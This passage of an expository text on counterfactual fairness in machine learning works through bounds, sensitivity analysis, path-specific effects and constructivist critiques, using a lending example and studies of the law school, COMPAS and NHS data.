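Consider again the disabled applicant who grew up poor and has no steady job. Suppose the lender has recorded childhood poverty, the only common cause of disability and employment. If we assume that disability never helps anyone get a job, the probability that this applicant would have had one without the disability is 20 percent. Without that assumption, the probability could be different.

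Suppose 100 people grew up poor. Of these, 50 would have a job if they had a disability, and 60 would if they did not. Let n be the number who would have a job either way.

| | Job without a disability | No job without a disability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job with a disability | n | 50 − n | 50 |
| No job with a disability | 60 − n | n − 10 | 50 |

None of these numbers can be negative, so n must be between 10 and 50. The applicant belongs to the bottom row, where the share who would have had a job without the disability is (60 − n)/50. This is 20 percent if n is 50 and 100 percent if n is 10. For the share to be 100 percent, disability would have to keep 50 people out of work and get jobs for 40 others, which is hard to believe but consistent with the records.

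Suppose the lender approves 80 percent of applicants with a steady job and 40 percent of those without one, whether or not they are disabled. The applicant has no steady job, so their chance of approval is 40 percent. Without the disability, it would have been between 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 40 = 48 percent and 80 percent. The lender therefore knows that the rule is unfair to this applicant, but knows only that the disability lowers their chance of approval by between 8 and 40 percentage points.

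### Using bounds to train a predictor

Wu, Zhang and Wu (2019), in *Counterfactual Fairness: Unidentification, Bound and Algorithm*, derive bounds for causal graphs without hidden confounders. They consider people with a given profile of features and ask how likely a favourable prediction would have been for them if A had been different. They prove that this probability is unidentifiable if and only if the profile includes a feature that descends from A and influences the prediction. Employment is such a feature in the lender's example.

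Their bounds let such features take whatever values make the prediction lowest or highest. Let W be the features that don't descend from A, and X those that do. If the profile includes every feature, then

$$\min_{x'} P(\hat{Y} = 1 \mid a', w, x') \;\le\; P(\hat{Y}_{a'} = 1 \mid a, w, x) \;\le\; \max_{x'} P(\hat{Y} = 1 \mid a', w, x').$$

For the applicant, this gives a range of 40 to 80 percent. The lower limit is below 48 percent because the formula ignores how common jobs are among people with and without a disability. The wider range includes the applicant's actual 40 percent, so it can't establish that the rule is unfair. But it would hold even if a hidden cause affected both disability and employment, since the rule gives everyone a chance of either 40 or 80 percent.

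Subtracting the actual probability from both limits gives a range for the unfairness, which an auditor can compare with a tolerance such as 0.05. The predictor is fair enough if the whole range lies between −0.05 and 0.05, and not fair enough if the whole range lies above 0.05 or below −0.05. Otherwise, the auditor can't tell from the data.

To build a fair predictor, Wu, Zhang and Wu adjust the predictions of any classifier. For each combination of features and original prediction, they choose the probability that the final prediction will be favourable. The expected error and the fairness constraints are both linear in these probabilities, so a linear programme can find the most accurate predictor whose bounds stay within the tolerance.

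This requirement is demanding. In the lender's example, the chances of approval for any disabled applicant and any non-disabled applicant with the same childhood would have to be within 5 percentage points of each other. Having a job could then change an applicant's chance by at most 10 points. With a tolerance of zero, having a job couldn't change it at all, which is consistent with the proof that only features in W are safe to use.

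Wu, Zhang and Wu tested the bounds on 100,000 records simulated from a model with five yes-or-no variables. Because they knew the model, they could calculate the true unfairness in each of four subgroups:

| Subgroup | Lower bound | True unfairness | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.105 | 0.328 | 0.399 |
| 2 | 0.177 | 0.467 | 0.471 |
| 3 | −0.082 | −0.038 | 0.147 |
| 4 | 0.145 | 0.145 | 0.374 |

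In three subgroups, the bounds alone are enough to establish unfairness. They then compared four predictors on these records and on the Adult census data. These are the results for logistic regression:

| Predictor | Accuracy, simulated data | Largest unfairness in any subgroup, simulated data | Accuracy, Adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 60.4% | 1.000 | 77.2% |
| Non-descendants of A only | 56.6% | 0 | 66.9% |
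| Residuals from an additive noise model | 59.7% | 1.000 | 73.9% |
| Limited by the bounds | 62.5% | 0.049 | 69.5% |

An unfairness of 1 means that everyone in the subgroup would have received the opposite prediction if A had been different. Residual correction performed this badly because additive noise models rarely suit yes-or-no variables. The predictor limited by the bounds was more accurate than ordinary logistic regression on the simulated data, probably because it could set a separate probability for each combination of features.

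On the Adult dataset, where the true unfairness is unknown, only the predictor limited by the bounds and the one that used non-descendants were certain to stay within the tolerance, assuming the causal graph was right. The predictor limited by the bounds was 2.5 points more accurate. Since the profile included every feature, this advantage probably comes from the tolerance of 0.05.

### Assuming a strength of confounding

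If the lender hadn't recorded childhood poverty, it couldn't tell from its records how many disabled people would have had a steady job without their disability. Any number from none to all of them would fit the records. The lender can narrow this range by assuming a limit on how strongly hidden causes affect disability.

One common limit is a number Γ, which is at least 1. It means that knowing a person's hidden factors u, in addition to their recorded features z, changes the odds that A = 1 by a factor of at most Γ:

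$$\frac{1}{\Gamma} \;\le\; \frac{\pi(z,u)\,/\,(1-\pi(z,u))}{\pi(z)\,/\,(1-\pi(z))} \;\le\; \Gamma.$$

Here π(z) is the probability that A = 1 given z, and π(z, u) is the probability given both z and u. If Γ is 1, there is no hidden confounding.

In the invented figures for 1,000 people, 56 percent of the 250 disabled people have a steady job, compared with 78 percent of the other 750. If Γ is 2, people who would lack a steady job even without a disability are between half and twice as common among disabled people as among the others. Their share among the others is 22 percent, so their share among disabled people is between 11 and 44 percent. Therefore, between 56 and 89 percent of disabled people would have had a steady job without the disability.

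| Γ | Lowest share with a steady job had they not been disabled | Highest share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78% | 78% |
| 1.5 | 67% | 85% |
| 2 | 56% | 89% |
| 3 | 34% | 93% |

When Γ reaches 2, the lowest share equals the actual 56 percent, so disability may not have reduced employment on average. Concluding that it did requires an argument that Γ is below 2.

That argument would fail here. The odds of being disabled are 250 to 750, or 1/3, overall. Among people who didn't grow up poor, they are 50 to 450, or 1/9, lower by a factor of 3. Because 80 percent of the disabled people grew up poor, adjusting for childhood poverty gives the true share as 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 90 = 66 percent. Disability did reduce employment, but the lender couldn't have shown this without a record of childhood poverty.

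Kilbertus and colleagues (2019) trace sensitivity analysis back at least to Jerome Cornfield's work on smoking and lung cancer. In such an analysis, researchers find out how strong a hidden cause would have to be to explain away an effect, then ask experts whether a cause that strong is plausible. Kilbertus and colleagues adapted this approach to counterfactual fairness, using the law school data that Kusner and colleagues analysed in 2017.

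### The law school data

The Law School Admission Council surveyed students at 163 American law schools. The data include the race, sex, earlier grades, admission test scores and first-year grades of 21,790 students. Kusner and colleagues wanted to predict first-year grades without discriminating by race or sex. They believed that both affect earlier grades and test scores, so a Level 1 predictor would have had no inputs.

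For their Level 2 predictor, they assumed that a student's unobserved knowledge, K, affects earlier grades, test scores and first-year grades. Race and sex also affect all three, but K is independent of race and sex. The equation for earlier grades, for example, is

$$G = b_G + w_K K + w_R R + w_S S + e_G,$$

where R is race and S is sex. They fitted the model to 80 percent of the students and used the inferred K to predict first-year grades. Their Level 3 predictor instead used the residuals of grades and test scores. These are the typical errors on the remaining 20 percent:

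| Inputs to the predictor | Error |
|---|---|
| All features, including race and sex | 0.873 |
| All features except race and sex | 0.894 |
| Residuals of grades and test scores | 0.918 |
| Knowledge, K | 0.929 |

The fair predictors have errors 5 to 6 percent higher than the predictor that uses every feature. To test the two unfair predictors, Kusner and colleagues assumed the knowledge model was true and simulated the same students with a different race. The predictions changed, but less for the predictor that didn't use race and sex.

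Both fair predictors depend on the assumption that the unobserved factors are independent of race and sex, and the table of errors does not show whether this is true.

### A budget for hidden correlation

Kilbertus and colleagues compare two models of the law school data. In both, race affects grades and test scores, and grades affect test scores:

$$G = f_G(A) + e_G, \qquad L = f_L(A, G) + e_L.$$

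The assumed model treats the errors e_G and e_L as independent. The confounded model gives them a correlation p, which represents a hidden common cause of grades and test scores. The analysis measures how unfair a predictor would be if a school designed it with the assumed model but the confounded model were true:

1. Fit the assumed model, calculate each student's residuals, and train a predictor f on them.
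2. Choose a value of p and fit the confounded model with p held at that value.
3. Use the confounded model to calculate the grades and test score each student would have had if their race had been different.
4. Calculate the residuals of these counterfactual students with the assumed model, as the school would, and run the predictor on them.
5. Square the difference between each student's two predictions and take the average.

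The result is the counterfactual unfairness,

$$\mathrm{CFU} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(f(\hat{e}_i) - f(\hat{e}'_i)\right)^2,$$

where ê is the pair of residuals for the actual student and ê′ the pair for the counterfactual one. If the assumed model is true, the two pairs are equal and the unfairness is zero.

In general, the analyst can't determine the correlation p from the data, so they set an upper limit, p_max, and look for the greatest unfairness within it. They can also work backwards by choosing an unacceptable level of unfairness, finding the smallest limit that allows it, and asking experts whether a correlation that large is plausible.

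With two features, Kilbertus and colleagues say that unfairness is greatest when the correlation equals the budget. With more features, an analyst can't always set every correlation to the maximum, because some combinations are impossible. For example, if one error term has correlation p with each of two others, and those two are uncorrelated with each other, p can't exceed 1/√2, or about 0.71. Kilbertus and colleagues therefore search for the worst combination numerically, adjusting the correlations in small steps. This search can stop too early, so the true worst case may be higher than the figure it finds.

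In the law school data, negative correlations caused less unfairness than positive ones. Unfairness rose sharply as p increased from 0, grew slowly between about 0.1 and 0.9, then rose again. Kilbertus and colleagues suspect that the initial jump comes from a small error in the model and the final rise from numerical instability.

The earlier algebra of grades and test scores also suggests why Kilbertus and colleagues found unfairness. In a linear model with all the arrows in this graph, the residuals stay fair whatever the correlation, so the unfairness must come from the curved terms in their equations or from their fitting method, which penalises large coefficients.

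They also analysed the 2014 staff survey of Britain's National Health Service. They averaged answers on a five-point scale to measure each person's health and their satisfaction with their job, their manager and the organisation. The task was to predict health fairly with respect to race. The confounded model allowed the errors of all three satisfaction scores to be correlated. As in the law school data, unfairness rose, levelled off, and rose slightly again at the end.

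#### The comparison with ordinary predictors

Kilbertus and colleagues report that, in both datasets, their predictor stayed fairer at every correlation they tried than two ordinary predictors, one that used all the features and race and one that left out race. However, the scores aren't comparable, because they measure different things. The fair predictor's score measures how much its predictions change when a person's race changes. An ordinary predictor's score is the average squared difference between its predictions and the fair predictor's, for the same people with their actual race.

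This comparison is flawed because a constant predictor, which is perfectly fair, would score badly on the second measure, since its predictions differ from those of the fair predictor. To measure all the predictors the same way, one would run the ordinary predictors on the counterfactual students from step 3.

Ball used a comparison of this kind in 2018. His measure divides the average change in the predictions by the average change in the outcomes, so 0 means a predictor is fair and about 1 means it is as unfair as the data. In his simulations, a predictor that merely left out A was generally unfair. The scores in the 2019 paper don't establish that its ordinary predictors are less fair than the residual-based one, though they may well be.

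#### What the budget leaves out

The budget covers hidden causes shared by two features, but not hidden causes, such as childhood poverty, that affect both A and a feature. These cause the largest errors in residual correction. In a linear model, a budget for them is easy to apply. If the spurious part of the slope of income on disability is at most k in either direction, the corrected score changes by at most k per unit of disability.

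Kilbertus (2021) adds in *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* that the method assumes all the arrows between recorded variables are correct. Ball simulated a designer who omits an arrow from A to a feature. Part of A's effect then stayed in the residual, and the predictor became more unfair as the missing effect grew. Omitting an arrow between two features mattered much less in his simulations, where the earlier feature didn't descend from A.

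### Training for the worst case

*Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* allows hidden causes to link A to the outcome, to a mediator, or to a recorded confounder. It aims for a form of path-specific fairness rather than counterfactual fairness. Three average effects must be close to zero: the direct effect of A, its indirect effect through the mediator, and the spurious effect. Because these are group averages, a predictor can meet the requirement and still be unfair to individuals.

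The designer chooses Γ and a limit for each effect. During training, the method calculates the lowest and highest possible values of each effect for the current predictor, and adds a penalty if either goes beyond the limit. The designer knows the predictor's formula, so the only uncertain part is how A changes the mediator.

To choose Γ, the designer can compare hidden causes with recorded ones, for example by arguing that no hidden cause is stronger than the strongest recorded one. An auditor of an existing predictor can instead raise Γ until the range of an effect includes zero, as in the steady-job example.

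The experiment tested three predictors on simulated data in which a hidden variable affects both A and the outcome. The table gives the bounds averaged over five runs at one level of confounding. The last column is the probability that the predictor ranks a random person with a positive outcome above a random person with a negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

| Predictor | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Correct rankings |
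|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.06 to 0.14 | −0.25 to −0.14 | 0.82 |
| Trained to be fair if nothing is hidden | 0.05 to 0.06 | −0.04 to −0.02 | 0.79 |
| Trained to be fair in the worst case | 0.00 to 0.01 | −0.02 to −0.01 | 0.76 |

Training for the worst case nearly eliminated the direct effect and reduced accuracy only modestly. But accuracy fell much more at the other three levels of confounding, from 0.86 with the ordinary predictor to 0.68 with the worst-case one, from 0.80 to 0.52, and from 0.75 to 0.58. A score of 0.52 is hardly better than guessing. The loss also doesn't rise steadily with the level of confounding, so some of it may come from difficulties in training.

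The experimenters then predicted the length of prison sentences for drug offences, using a survey of American prisoners. They treated race as the protected attribute and prison history as the mediator, and left out family crime history and citizenship so that these would act as hidden causes. The ordinary predictor gave non-white offenders much longer sentences than white ones. The predictor trained with Γ = 2 gave both groups sentences of similar length, but its mean squared error was 4.96, compared with 3.24 for the ordinary predictor. Raising Γ from 1 to 4 increased the error only slightly, so most of the added error seems to come from requiring fairness at all rather than from allowing for hidden causes.

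### Discovery algorithms that allow hidden causes

The methods so far start from a known graph. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* instead begins with Fast Causal Inference (FCI), a discovery algorithm that allows for hidden confounders.

Suppose again that distance from the city centre, B, is a collider between religion, A, and income. If hidden causes are possible, the data show only that B affects neither A nor income. FCI therefore draws the line between A and B with an arrowhead at B and a circle at A. The circle means that the data don't determine the mark at that end.

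A fourth variable, such as commuting time (D), can settle more. Suppose D is associated with A, but not among people with the same B. If D affected B, or if they shared a hidden cause, B would be a collider between A and D, which the data rule out. So B must affect D, and B and D can't share a hidden cause. Like other discovery algorithms, FCI assumes faithfulness.

The researchers applied FCI to the COMPAS scores, which run from 1 to 10. They turned every variable into a yes-or-no question, such as whether a defendant is Black, is over 30, has more than two prior offences, or has a score above 5. FCI produced a class of possible graphs. The researchers then ruled out arrows between protected attributes, arrows from the criminal record to a protected attribute, and arrows from the current charge to prior offences. They allowed hidden common causes wherever they were consistent with the class,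 and kept a single graph.

In that graph, race has no causal path to the score, so changing a defendant's race can't change the score. COMPAS therefore satisfies counterfactual fairness with respect to race by construction. Yet Black defendants were 25.4 percentage points more likely than others to get a high score. The study attributes the whole gap to hidden common causes and estimates the spurious effect at 0.235 to 0.277, but this doesn't settle whether the gap is unfair.

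The interval is narrow because, under this graph, the only quantity to estimate is the gap between the two groups' rates. If race has no effect on the score, the spurious effect must equal that gap, which simple subtraction gives as 0.254.

The finding that the score is counterfactually fair therefore depends on the graph having no causal path from race to the score. The same paper's introductory example includes an arrow from race to prior criminal records, because judges may treat the same act more strictly when the defendant is Black. If that arrow belongs in the COMPAS graph and prior records affect the score, there is a causal path from race to the score. The researchers acknowledge that another discovery algorithm could produce a different graph. Their method can combine several graphs, which would probably have widened the interval, but they used only one.

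#### Age and sex

The results for age and sex are much less precise. These are the 95 percent intervals from the paper's summary table:

| Attribute | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Spurious effect | Observed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0 | 0 | 0.235 to 0.277 | 0.254 |
| Age | 0.033 to 0.451 | −0.111 to −0.035 | −0.261 to 0.316 | −0.202 |
| Sex | 0 | −0.020 to 0.166 | −0.128 to 0.152 | 0.063 |

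The observed gap equals the spurious effect plus the indirect effect minus the direct effect. A positive direct effect of age therefore means that being under 30 raises the chance of a high score. The interval for the spurious effect of age is 58 percentage points wide in the table, though the paper's text gives a width of 42. The interval for sex is 28 points wide. Neither interval shows whether hidden causes raise or lower the relevant group's scores.

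The researchers also estimated the quantity in Kusner and colleagues' definition, which takes a defendant's charge and prior offences into account. For a woman charged with a misdemeanour who had at most two prior offences, being a man would have raised the chance of a high score by 8 to 47 percentage points. For a woman charged with a felony who had more than two, it would have lowered the chance by 2 to 41 points. The intervals for the other two combinations include zero. If the graph is right, these results suggest that COMPAS isn't counterfactually fair with respect to sex, but they depend on how the method produces its intervals.

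#### Why the intervals are not worst-case bounds

The method is Bayesian and starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible causal models, which it updates with the data. It represents each hidden cause as a variable with a limited number of values, such as 20 when studying race. The paper proves that this is enough to reproduce any data and any value of the fairness measure. A computer then draws 4,000 models that fit the data and calculates the measure for each. The 95 percent interval leaves out the lowest and highest 2.5 percent of the results.

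When a quantity is unidentifiable, the data rule out some values, but how likely each of the rest is depends on the prior. For the disabled applicant without a steady job, the records allow any probability from 20 to 100 percent. A researcher whose prior treats all these values as equally likely would get a 95 percent interval of 22 to 98 percent. Another researcher might think that whether someone has a job with a disability is only weakly related to whether they would have one without it. That prior would be concentrated near 60 percent and might give an interval of 50 to 70 percent. The records fit both priors equally well, so a million more records wouldn't bring the two intervals closer together.

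An extreme value can therefore be compatible with the data and still fall outside the interval, because few of the models that are likely under the prior produce it. The researchers suggest approximating the worst case with the lowest and highest of all the draws. This is better than discarding 5 percent of the draws, but 4,000 draws may still miss rare models. The sampling can also fail altogether, as it did when the researchers tried to estimate the counterfactual effect of age for defendants with at most two prior offences.

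## Whether a disparity that the attribute did not cause is unfair

Under counterfactual fairness, a disparity is unfair only if the protected attribute, A, causes it. The COMPAS score passed the audit for race despite a gap of 25 percentage points between Black defendants and others, because the chosen graph had no causal path from race to the score. Replacing an arrow out of A with a hidden common cause can make a predictor count as fair without changing any of its predictions.

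Counterfactual fairness permits a disparity that comes from common causes of the attribute and the outcome, because the attribute did not cause it. Whether that is right depends on whether such a disparity is unfair and on who should address it.

### Direct, indirect and spurious effects

Zhang and Bareinboim (2017), in *Fairness in Decision-Making*, split the gap between two groups into three parts. Let a₁ be the disadvantaged group and a₀ the other, and let M stand for the mediators between A and the outcome Y. For people in the disadvantaged group, the three effects on the probability of an outcome y are

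$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Direct} &= P(Y_{a_0, M_{a_1}} = y \mid a_1) - P(Y = y \mid a_1)\\
\text{Indirect} &= P(Y_{a_0, M_{a_1}} = y \mid a_1) - P(Y_{a_0} = y \mid a_1)\\
\text{Spurious} &= P(Y_{a_0} = y \mid a_1) - P(Y = y \mid a_0)
\end{aligned}$$

and the gap is

$$P(Y = y \mid a_1) - P(Y = y \mid a_0) = \text{Spurious} + \text{Indirect} - \text{Direct}.$$

In the invented figures for 1,000 people, childhood poverty is the only common cause of disability and having a steady job. Suppose a lender approves 80 percent of non-disabled applicants with a steady job and 40 percent of those without one. For disabled applicants, both rates are 10 percentage points lower.

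| Group | With a steady job | Approved |
|---|---|---|
| Disabled people | 56% | 52.4% |
| The same people, if the lender treated them as non-disabled | 56% | 62.4% |
| The same people, if they had not been disabled | 66% | 66.4% |
| Non-disabled people | 78% | 71.2% |

Each step down the table is one effect. The lender's different treatment accounts for 10 points of the gap (a direct effect of 10 in the formula), the effect of disability on employment for 4 points (an indirect effect of −4), and childhood poverty for 4.8 points (a spurious effect of −4.8). The formula subtracts the direct effect because it measures what disabled people would gain from equal treatment, while the other two terms measure what they lose.

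If the records include every common cause, C, they are enough to calculate all three effects. The spurious effect is

$$\sum_{c} P(Y = y \mid a_0, c)\,\big[P(c \mid a_1) - P(c \mid a_0)\big].$$

Here the lender approves 64 percent of non-disabled people who grew up poor and 76 percent of those who didn't. Eighty percent of the disabled people grew up poor, compared with 40 percent of the non-disabled people, so the effect is 0.4 × 64 − 0.4 × 76 = −4.8 points.

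Zhang and Bareinboim give an example in which the entire gap is spurious. A company hires only highly educated people. In this imagined society, education makes people less religious, so the company hires fewer believers, and a rejected applicant sues. Religion has no effect on hiring. An expert witness who measures only the effects of religion, as counterfactual fairness does, will find nothing to explain the gap.

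Separating the effects also shows which remedy would reduce a gap most. In one of their simulations, the gap was 0.352. Removing the direct effect would have reduced it to 0.277, removing the indirect effect to 0.306, and removing the spurious effect to 0.121.

The proposal is to judge each effect separately, which Plečko and Bareinboim connect to two legal doctrines. Disparate treatment forbids a direct effect. Disparate impact covers practices that look neutral but harm a protected group, though an employer can defend such a practice as a business necessity, for example because the job requires the qualification. Judging each effect separately therefore doesn't settle whether the 4.8 points are unfair, but it requires someone to say explicitly whether they are.

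### The case for the acquittal

The main argument for ignoring spurious effects is that discrimination means treating people worse because of an attribute. Childhood poverty hurts a non-disabled applicant as much as a disabled one, so the 4.8 points aren't a harm of disability.

The remedy should then address the cause. If the lender raised the approval rate of everyone who grew up poor by 12 points, the spurious effect would disappear and the other two effects would stay the same. This would help 500 people, 300 of whom aren't disabled. Raising the approval rate of disabled people by 4.8 points would close the gap by the same amount, but it would miss those 300 people and help 50 disabled people who didn't grow up poor. Because disability doesn't cause childhood poverty, counterfactual fairness permits the better remedy but doesn't require it.

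The best remedy may not involve the lender. Mitchell and colleagues point out that causal graphs can help people design interventions, such as reducing poverty, that come long before a decision.

### The case against it

The argument is weaker for race, because the common causes are often themselves results of racial injustice. In Mitchell and colleagues' graph of hiring, a complex historical process determines both a person's race and their family's economic position at birth. Family wealth then affects education and hiring. The resulting disparity is not an effect of the applicant's own race, so the causal definitions of fairness allow it. Definitions of health disparity, by contrast, include differences that arise through economic position at birth.

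Birthplace raises the same problem. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* draws an arrow from birthplace to race and gives historical segregation as a possible reason. If that graph were right, a court could use a score based entirely on birthplace and still satisfy counterfactual fairness with respect to race. Zhang and Bareinboim count disparities that arise through common causes as a form of indirect discrimination. Their example is redlining, in which banks refuse services to certain areas whose racial composition differs from that of other areas.

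The law doesn't clearly support calling such a disparity fair either. Plečko and Bareinboim note that American plaintiffs often have to show a strong causal connection between a practice and a disparity. But the cause they have to prove is the practice rather than the protected attribute. A bank's use of birthplace can cause a racial gap in lending even if nobody's race affected where they were born.

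An institution that considers a spurious gap unfair could compensate for it by favouring the disadvantaged group directly. Zhang and Bareinboim call such a policy narrowly tailored if the advantage it gives is no larger than the gap that would otherwise remain. In the lending example, the lender would first stop treating disabled applicants worse, which would leave a gap of 8.8 points. It could then favour them by up to that amount. Any such policy violates counterfactual fairness, because it makes the decision depend on disability.

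### Protecting the causes of the attribute

Kusner and colleagues' reply to the example of the mother's race suggests another response, which is to protect the causes of a protected attribute too. The effect of the mother's race on her child's prospects then counts as an effect of a protected attribute. If a designer protects every common cause of the original attribute and the outcome, no spurious effect remains, and the gap consists entirely of effects that are unfair under counterfactual fairness. The dispute is then about which attributes to protect.

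This works if the records include the cause. In the earlier linear model, childhood poverty, C, is an unrecorded cause of both disability, A, and income, X, with X = −0.2A − 0.8C + e_X. If the lender protects both disability and poverty, a fair score must stay the same when an intervention changes either of them. The score X + 0.2A + 0.8C passes because it equals e_X, but the lender can't calculate it without knowing C. No score based on A and X alone can pass unless it is constant, because interventions could hold disability fixed while changing poverty, and therefore income, by any amount.

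Knowing the coefficients wouldn't help, because the lender still wouldn't know exactly how poor a particular applicant had been. Proxies such as free school meals might only let it estimate that poverty lowers income by 0.8 per unit. Removing the whole association between income and disability, by using the score X + 0.6A, wouldn't be enough either. One more unit of poverty raises disability by 0.5 and lowers income by 0.9, so the score still falls by 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6.

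Protecting an unrecorded cause therefore sets a higher standard without giving the lender a way to meet it. The lender would at least know that a score based on income fails that standard. Under the shorter list of protected attributes, using income would have counted as fair if disability had no effect on income.

Some causes also can't go on the list of protected attributes because they aren't attributes of individuals. Segregation, for example, shaped the lives of everyone in the records, so a designer can't ask how the prediction would change if one applicant had a different value of it. The designer can protect only the individual attributes that segregation affected, such as birthplace or parents' wealth, and has to decide how many generations to go back.

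### Whether race and sex are separate causes

So far, we have assumed that there is a fact about whether A causes a feature, the feature causes A, or something else causes both. Kohler-Hausmann (2019) rejects this assumption for race in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*. The title refers to a 1984 comedy sketch in which Murphy wears white make-up to see how New York treats him as a white man.

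Kohler-Hausmann takes the constructivist view that racial categories come from a history of slavery, colonisation, forced labour and segregation, not from biology. Anyone who asks what would have happened if a person's race had been different and everything else the same must treat race as something separate from this history, such as skin colour. Constructivists consider that a mistake about what race is. Kohler-Hausmann also argues that discrimination is a "thick" concept, meaning that the word both describes and condemns an action. Measuring an effect of race therefore can't establish discrimination without a moral argument about why the action is wrong.

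*Beneath every application of causal inference to ML* (2023) makes a similar criticism of Pearl's account of employment cases, in which the question is whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of another race and all else had been equal.

*What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) directs the objection at causal graphs. These graphs assume modularity, which means that each arrow represents a mechanism that one could change without changing the others. The assumption fails for what the paper calls constitutive features, which are part of what makes a category what it is. For example, two hydrogen atoms and an oxygen atom make up a water molecule rather than cause it. Removing a hydrogen atom leaves a hydroxide ion, a different substance with different effects.

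Their main example is religion. They argue that it is wrong to draw a causal arrow in either direction between being Catholic and attending Sunday Mass or believing in the infallibility of the Pope, because these practices and beliefs are part of what being Catholic means. An individual who rejects papal infallibility and never goes to Mass may still be Catholic. But if all Catholics went to synagogue on Saturdays instead of Mass on Sundays, the word "Catholic" would no longer mean the same thing, and one couldn't assume that being Catholic would still have the same effects.

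They say the same about sex and department choice at Berkeley. Part of what sex means socially is that people see mathematics as a male subject and that more men apply to study it. In a world where men and women applied to mathematics equally often, sex would mean something else, so how the university would treat women there may not show whether it discriminates in the actual world.

They illustrate why this matters morally with an admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. This is irrational and perhaps cruel, but it isn't the same wrong as rejecting women, since earlobes make no difference to the rest of anyone's life. On their view, a direct effect of sex is discriminatory only because of the wider pattern of ways sex affects people's lives, which causal graphs represent as indirect effects. If so, judging the direct and indirect effects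 separately leaves out what made the direct effect wrong.

If a feature is part of what constitutes the attribute, it would be a mistake to draw a causal arrow between them in either direction or to posit a hidden common cause. This differs from unidentifiability, where a right answer exists but can't be determined from the data, because here there would be no right answer even with complete knowledge.

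Disability can raise the same difficulty. If an agency defines disability as a limit on the work a person can do, losing work is part of the disability itself, whereas if the agency defines it as a medical impairment, losing work can be an effect. A column labelled "disability" may follow either definition.

### Replies to the objection

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann cite *Race and Sex Are Causes*, a 2014 commentary by Clark Glymour and Madelyn Glymour, among works arguing that something can be a cause even if nobody can manipulate it. This is a good answer to people who say that race can't be a cause because no experiment can change it. But Kohler-Hausmann's objection is about what changing someone's race would consist of, so it would still apply if the change were easy.

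Kusner and colleagues reply that an intervention on race is shorthand for many narrower ones, which at least makes the question more precise. According to Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), the predominant view in causal inference now defines the effect of race as the effect of perceived race, and researchers commonly equate that effect with disparate treatment. This definition leaves out segregated schools and neighbourhoods, which counterfactual fairness was meant to include. Including them requires more interventions, and the objection then applies to any that change what race is.

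Another possible reply is based on timing. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann say that causes come before their effects, whereas a thing and its constituents exist together. A woman's sex at birth preceded her choice of department by about 20 years, so it could have influenced that choice even if department choice is also part of what sex means socially. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would presumably answer that the variable then represents only a physical characteristic, which on its own matters no more morally than the shape of an earlobe. But a physical characteristic can start a process that does matter morally, as when teachers steer girls away from mathematics.

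The objection is also hard to apply. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann don't say how to determine which features are constitutive, and they leave open whether papal infallibility is one. They propose diagrams of what makes up a category, but a lender couldn't work out from these diagrams how to calculate a score.

For a Level 1 predictor, the distinction between features that A causes and features that make up A may not matter much. The predictor has to leave out every descendant of A, and a cautious designer could leave out the features that make up A as well, without needing to know which are which. Residual correction is more vulnerable, because it subtracts the effect of A on a feature, and there is no such effect if the feature is part of A. Path-specific fairness is vulnerable too, because it requires changing A while holding some of those features fixed.

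### Backtracking counterfactuals

All the counterfactuals so far replace the equation for A and keep the person's background factors. A backtracking counterfactual instead keeps every equation and changes the background factors that would have had to be different for A to differ.

Take the applicant with A = 1 and X = −1. If childhood poverty affects both disability and income, the equation for disability is A = 0.5C + e_A. For A to have been 0, the applicant must have grown up less poor, had a lower error e_A, or both. Many combinations would work, so we need a rule for choosing one. Suppose we choose the smallest change, measured relative to how much each factor varies. This means minimising

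$$(\Delta C)^2 + \frac{(\Delta e_A)^2}{0.75} \quad\text{subject to}\quad 0.5\,\Delta C + \Delta e_A = -1.$$

The solution is a fall of 0.5 in poverty and 0.75 in the error. Income rises by 0.2 because of the milder disability and by 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 because of the less deprived childhood, which brings it to −0.4. The same rule gives the same answer in the two earlier models, where disability affects income or income affects disability:

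| Source of the association | Income had A been 0, by intervention | Income had A been 0, by backtracking |
|---|---|---|
| Disability affects income | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Income affects disability | −1 | −0.4 |
| Disability and childhood poverty both affect income | −0.8 | −0.4 |

Under this rule, the direction of the arrow no longer affects whether a predictor counts as fair. The score X + 0.6A is fair in all three models, and income alone is unfair in all three. Demographic parity gives the same results. They agree because the rule ignores the difference between harm that disability causes and harm that only accompanies it.

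The verdict would change under a rule that held the applicant's childhood fixed. Only the error could then change, so income in the model with childhood poverty would be −0.8, as with an intervention. Someone therefore has to decide which parts of a person's background to treat as fixed, because the data don't determine this.

#### Keeping the attribute fixed

Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2024), in *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse*, use backtracking without changing A. They ask what would explain a different decision for someone whose race, sex or age stays the same. This avoids interventions on social categories, so it doesn't require modularity.

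Suppose an employer makes an offer to everyone in the majority group, but only to minority applicants whose qualifications are above average. A majority applicant can get an offer with any qualifications, while a minority applicant has only one way to get one. Bynum and colleagues compare people's opportunities by choosing a set S of things that a person could change, such as qualifications. Let E be what is known about a person: their features, their value of A and the decision they actually received. A predictor gives that person equal opportunity if, for every possible decision d,

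$$P(S^* \mid \hat{Y}^* = d, E) = P(S^* \mid \hat{Y}^* = d).$$

The asterisks mark the imagined world. The left side describes the qualifications this person might have in worlds where the decision is d, and the right side describes the same for the whole population. If qualifications are normally distributed with a variance of 1, minority applicants who get offers average 0.8 standard deviations above the mean, whereas majority applicants who get offers average at the mean, so the employer fails the test.

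One test of the definition used simulated hiring data with age as the protected attribute. When both age groups had the same distribution of qualifications, every predictor that used only things people could change satisfied the definition. When one qualification also depended on circumstances related to age, perhaps because of unequal access to training, no predictor satisfied it. Even random decisions failed, because the qualifications of the people selected differed between age groups just as they did among all applicants.

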